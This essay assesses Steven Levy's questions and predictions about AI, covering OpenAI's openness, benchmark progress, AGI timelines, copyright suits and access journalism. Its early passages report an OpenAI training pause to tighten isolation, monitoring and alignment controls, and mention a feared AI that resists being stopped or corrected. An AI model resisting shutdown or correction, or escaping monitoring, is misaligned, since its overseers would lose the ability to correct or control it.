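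The founders read this argument after someone sent Musk a link to the essay and he passed it on. Sutskever's email about becoming less open was a reply to it. He accepted that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. Alexander's essay does not fully explain why OpenAI became less open. Altman had planned for exceptions months before, and a company that needs billions of dollars a year has an obvious commercial reason to keep its best work to itself. Still, within a month of telling Levy that everything would be open, the founders had privately conceded that it shouldn't stay that way.

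They found the objection persuasive, but events have only partly supported it. The hard takeoff has not happened so far. Seven years separate GPT-2 from GPT-6 Astra, people could study and use many models released in between, and several companies have kept pace with one another. By Alexander's own reasoning, OpenAI's original plan looked best in this kind of world.

Alexander's fear about control held up better. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including work on Astra, after an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company used the pause to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment controls. It also trained Astra to respect safety restrictions more reliably. These measures guard against harm a model does on its own, as well as harm its users ask for. Neither Levy's question nor Altman's answer covered the first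 danger. But OpenAI was able to stop, make changes and carry on, whereas the AI that Alexander feared would have resisted.

Nobody has properly tested the claim about Dr. Amoral, because OpenAI never published its strongest systems. But secrecy did not give Dr. Good much extra time. An analyst told O'Brien in June 2026 that OpenAI appeared to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic, and in September Semafor described the company as trying to regain the initiative. Alexander had ended his essay worrying that competition between the labs was already so intense that caution would lose out whatever OpenAI decided.

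### How much credit the question earns Levy

Levy's questions have held up better than most of the answers. He asked whether a released model would help the wrong person, a question that a reporter in 2015 could easily have ignored and that OpenAI now has to settle before it releases a model. Lashinsky (2015), in *Why Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman are Funding Smart Machines*, asked his *Fortune* readers whether the idea of intelligent machines dominating humankind frightened them, and answered "Me neither." Levy took the founders' ambition seriously enough to ask what would follow if they succeeded. He also got Altman to commit himself, and without the interview a critic would have only the announcement's softer language about encouraging researchers to publish.

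Levy's question was still not a forecast. He didn't say that Dr. Evil would turn up, how likely that was, or that OpenAI would close its models in response. A reporter who asks about a danger isn't wrong if it never materialises, as a forecaster who predicted it would be. Levy also wasn't the first to raise the danger, since the founders had already debated it. And he pictured a human villain using AI as a tool, which left out the possibility that worried Alexander most.

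Alexander also chose the passages he wanted to argue with, and Levy may have asked other questions that day that look dull or misguided now.

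## What Levy himself said he expected, and how it has fared

Levy has also given interviews, and in three of them he talked about where AI is going. He answered questions from the newsletter C_NCENTRATE in about September 2023, when his OpenAI feature was coming out. The CJR interview dates from mid-May 2025, since *The evolving relationship between tech companies and the media* (Roush, 2025) excerpted it on May 17. On September 24, 2025, he spent half an hour on a podcast about AI. TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 838 transcript* (2025) of the episode is software-generated, so some of the wording may be slightly off.

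### Is AI overhyped?

Levy told CJR that he didn't need a publicist to tell him large language models were a big deal, because anyone who used one could see it doing things that computers couldn't do a few years earlier.

Four months after offering that framing, Levy made a forecast. He told TWiT that he expected AI to get "significantly better", and contrasted himself with sceptics like the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who by Levy's account thought progress had reached a plateau. Plenty of people thought the forecast would be wrong. Later in the same episode, Leo Laporte, one of the hosts, said that AI seemed to be plateauing a little.

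Three measures cover roughly the period since then.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures a model's time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, gives the same tasks to the model, and works out how long a task can take people before the model fails more often than it succeeds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. That is a little under five doublings in twenty months, or one about every four months. The comparison is rough because METR took the later figure from a new and harder set of tasks.

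The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that someone had paid a professional to do. Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026).

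FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish the best models.

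Levy's forecast has been borne out, since a plateau in September 2025 would have left all three numbers roughly where they were. His reasoning was thin, though. The only reason he gave was that the models were already impressive. He had good grounds for saying so, but it is a weak reason to expect better models the next year.

Whether AI is overhyped is harder to judge because it depends on whose claims are meant. The journalist Max Read, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), separates people who doubt that the technology works from people who accept that it works but doubt that anyone will make money from it. The three measures are evidence against the first view but have little bearing on the second. A client who gives ten freelance projects to AI gets about four acceptable results, and still has to find out which four. The index doesn't include the cost of that checking or measure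 how many clients would tolerate it.

Levy was cautious about whether AI would make money. When Laporte pointed out that none of the AI companies was profitable, Levy replied that they were spending on the assumption that trillions of dollars would eventually come, and that "if it doesn't happen, it doesn't happen." Anthropic has since sold shares to the public and become one of the world's largest companies, according to WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash*. But a share price reflects what investors expect, so a high valuation could itself be a result of hype. Some of the revenue is also hard to interpret. The podcast's hosts discussed Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would spend the money on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would book those sales as revenue even if nobody else wanted what OpenAI did with the chips.

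The hosts also read out a blog post in which Sam Altman wrote that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer. Benchmarks can't confirm claims like this, so a mathematics score gives someone who thought it was hype in 2025 no reason to change their mind.

The measures also don't track harm, although a more capable system can do more of it. In the same answer, Levy told CJR that there were real dangers and that not everything about AI was good.

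### AGI without a date

Levy declined to say when AGI would arrive, and he would be proved wrong only if it arrived and made no difference.

For comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario. All its authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts aren't due yet either, but they can be scored in January 2028. An author who said 65% will get a Brier score of about 0.12 if AI reaches that level before 2028 and 0.42 if it doesn't.

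Dates also let readers see when forecasters change their minds and ask why. Before the update, even the author who expected AI researchers to be replaceable soonest gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. The group's views have since changed. Levy may have changed his mind just as much since May 2025, but his forecast is too broad for readers to tell.

Levy has used a date to judge someone else's forecast. He told TWiT that Mark Zuckerberg had expected virtual reality to take over within ten years of his buying Oculus, a headset maker, and that more than ten years had passed without that happening.

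The other difficulty is the term "AGI" itself. Levy said on the podcast that AGI would be "a moving goalpost" for a while, as AI had been before it. His example was Deep Blue's match, which he said people had thought settled something. He mentioned that *Newsweek*'s "Brain's Last Stand" cover line was for his own story, though he may not have written the line himself. He had also been talking to people at AI companies who believed they had almost reached AGI and now had to think about what it was.

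This modest forecast has been borne out. When OpenAI launched Astra a year later, it couldn't say plainly whether it had reached AGI, its stated goal. That partly excuses Levy's refusal to give a date, since a date for something undefined would have meant little. The AI Futures Project avoids the problem by forecasting what AI will be able to do, without trying to say whether it counts as AGI.

Levy expects the world of 2065 to be harder for us to recognise than the world of 2025 would be for someone from 1985. It is too early to judge this prediction. Judging it will depend on how bewildered a visitor from 1985 would have been by 2025, which is already debatable. A smartphone would amaze the visitor, but the kitchen, the car and the office would look familiar.

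Levy also told TWiT that AI could be the biggest turning point of all, bigger than the internet. Because he said only that it "could be," no outcome can prove him wrong.

### Jobs, hacking and concentration

When asked about his worries, Levy first talked about jobs. He said AI did some things as well as people or better, and many others at a "pretty good" level, which was enough for people to lose their jobs. He cited recent studies suggesting that people looking for entry-level work were suffering most, and thought companies were making a mistake by not hiring them, because nobody would then be learning to do the senior jobs. That damage would take a decade or so to appear, so it is too early to judge the claim. The Remote Labor Index result makes the first half of his argument more plausible, since far more of AI's work is now good enough to sell, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a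 job.

He also said that AI would automate malicious hacking and probably already was doing so. That prediction seems partly borne out. OpenAI's report on Astra made clear that AI can now do this, but the report was about what a model can do when its maker uses it, and it is weaker evidence of what criminals have done with one.

His third worry was that AI would concentrate power. Many startups build products on top of the big companies' models, and Levy expected the models to do much of what those startups' products did. The cost of data centres would also concentrate power, because the companies that built them would need to earn the money back. A handful of AI developers have become enormous, as he expected, but one of them, Anthropic, was a small startup three years ago, so newcomers evidently could still join them. Levy didn't say how much concentration he expected or by when, so the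 claim is too vague to score.

### The copyright cases

Levy called the Authors Guild's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft "a jump ball". Authors Alliance reported in November 2026, in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, that the combined cases by authors and news publishers were still pending, so it is too early to judge his assessment.

Rulings in other cases suggest that he described the odds sensibly. These cases concern fair use, the part of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reports that two judges in California ruled in favour of AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said that copying of this kind will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of case summaries from Westlaw,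 a legal database, when it used them to train a rival search tool. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so OpenAI's lawyers can argue that the ruling doesn't apply to OpenAI.

Levy's example favoured the companies. He reminded CJR that authors and publishers had lost their earlier fight with Google, when a judge ruled that fair use covered Google Books. Someone relying on that precedent alone would have given the authors a less than even chance of winning.

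Levy discussed the $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement in September 2025, before the judge had accepted it. He said on the podcast that it was only a first step and that the precedent that mattered was the one on fair use. He was right, because the settlement resolved little about the law. Anthropic paid for pirating books, and the judge had already ruled that training on books it had bought was fair use. One of the podcast's hosts observed that if the company had bought Levy's books, he would have earned about two dollars on each. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reports.

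The settlement did change his mind about payment. He told TWiT that he had been undecided, and more sympathetic to Silicon Valley than most of his colleagues on the Guild's council. He saw the appeal of the argument that a language model brings together the world's knowledge for anyone to use. But he said a model isn't like a bright person who reads a lot, because millions of people will use it. Then he saw the figure of $3,000 a book, and said the money could help renovate a bathroom. It would come to $39,000 for his books and the five by his wife, Teresa Carpenter, if all of them qualified and the couple kept the whole sum.

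Levy has so far been right to doubt Congress. He told CJR that Congress ought to write an explicit rule that was fair to everybody, but that this was "too much to ask" these days. By late 2026 the courts were still working the question out without one. He deserves only a little credit for this easy prediction, because Congress seldom settles anything this contentious in eighteen months.

In 2023 Levy told C_NCENTRATE that courts or legislators might drastically limit what companies could train on, and that OpenAI and others would then "spend a fortune on licensing". The limits haven't come, so the forecast hasn't been tested, but companies began paying for licences anyway. *The Atlantic*, Vox Media and *Le Monde* have all made deals with OpenAI. The sums may not amount to a fortune. Read said that OpenAI had apparently offered between one and five million dollars for a publication's archive,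 which he called "no money at all". He worked out that his own long article for *New York* magazine might be worth between five and fifty dollars.

Levy thinks a fairer system is practical. Music licensing already divides small payments among many people, and he suggested, without giving a date, that researchers who study the insides of models might one day be able to say that 6% of an answer came from *Hackers*. Someone would first have to decide what the 6% meant. It might measure how much the answer would change if the model had never seen the book, but nobody can afford to retrain a large model without each book in turn, so the figure would always be an estimate.

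### Does access serve the companies?

Camille Bromley interviewed Read a month before she interviewed Levy for CJR, and her question to Levy about repeating executives' claims resembles the argument Read had made. Read criticized Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, who had both told readers to take the approach of AGI seriously, but he didn't mention Levy.

Read objected to the term AGI, though not to journalists saying that AI was powerful. In his view, the term has no agreed, measurable definition and makes readers imagine a single moment when the monster wakes up, while the changes AI is already making to workplaces and politics get less attention. He also thought the term was worth money to AI companies. A company that seems about to transform the economy can raise funds more easily, and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft let it end the partnership once its board declared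 that it had reached AGI. A reporter who treats AGI as real and approaching is therefore doing Altman a favour. Read thought such coverage mattered more for AI than for something like Facebook, which needed millions of people to sign up. The decision to replace workers with AI will rest with a fairly small number of executives and politicians, who read the newspapers.

Some of this applies to Levy. He relayed other people's dates for AGI to CJR, which is the habit Read complains about. He did better on the podcast, where he said the term was hard to define and brought up the Microsoft contract himself as a reason the definition mattered.

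Read also doubted that people looking back in fifty or a hundred years would consider chatbots the biggest story of the time. It is too early to know whether he was right, but events in the first year and a half suggest otherwise. WNYC describes 2026 as a year when AI seemed to dominate social, economic and political debate, and data centres became a key issue in the midterm elections.

Levy defended access by arguing that the detail it provides serves critics as well as admirers. How readers used his profiles is a fair test of that claim.

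The OpenAI profile more or less passes, because it left one reader with both admiration and a serious complaint. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, called the profile "wonderful", and its writer said he had never before seen in print the story of how OpenAI's researchers experienced the discovery that led to GPT. He came away with more sympathy for them. He also concluded that they lived in a bubble, "tragically detached from the rest of the world", and could no longer hear criticism. But his complaint was about the researchers' state of mind, and a company could have little trouble with readers who feel that outsiders will never understand it. The profile persuaded him that the researchers' belief was deep, which is different from helping him judge whether it was true.

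C_NCENTRATE offers a better example of the use Levy has in mind. Its interviewer cited a passing remark in the feature that building AGI seemed to excite OpenAI's researchers more than making it safe did, and asked whether such a company could ever be ethical. Levy replied more harshly than he had written, saying that some people at OpenAI and other labs saw a real chance that AGI would wipe everyone out and had "decided unilaterally that it's worth the risk". He added that he had pressed Altman on how anyone would know when AGI had arrived, and had printed the answers, which Altman admitted were vague.

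There is much less evidence for the Anthropic profile. Bromley told Levy she remembered how the company's staff treated Claude, its AI model, as something like another employee. Levy said he hadn't expected Claude to become a theme, and noticed only after sitting in meetings where it kept coming up. The staff's treatment of Claude could suggest either that they have lost perspective or that the product works, but Bromley drew neither conclusion.

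The weak point in Levy's defence is that the companies decide whether to let him in. He said that AI companies give a journalist access because it is in their interest, and that Anthropic found his visit useful. A company that expected to come out badly would presumably refuse. Levy can push back once he has access. For his Microsoft story he asked for interviews about the company's anticompetitive behaviour towards Slack, a rival, and he says the piece included things that Microsoft wouldn't have chosen. But companies can also stop granting access, which is a risk for a reporter who depends on it. After his book on Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would ever get such access again, which suggests the book was more than publicity.

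Levy's own magazine, *Wired*, now has a different reputation. Columbia Journalism Review's *No Fanboys Need Apply* (2026) reports that *Wired*'s staff see their job as holding the most powerful companies and people to account, which has made the magazine unpopular with much of the industry. Reporters can do this work without a company's invitation. They can find out what a company wants to hide, but they are less likely to notice how people talk about Claude in a meeting.

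Levy has grown more critical too. In the Riptide interview he had said that people like Zuckerberg kept the hacker spirit after they became billionaires. By September 2025 he was telling TWiT that the ideals that drew him to the subject were "no longer so much in play" at the biggest companies. He believed that Zuckerberg had honestly struggled with Facebook's effects while Levy was reporting the book, but that enormous wealth had since cut such people off from everyone else. One of the hosts asked whether Silicon Valley had changed or had finally shown what it was. Levy's answer had some of each, though if Silicon Valley had always been like this, he had missed it despite decades of access.
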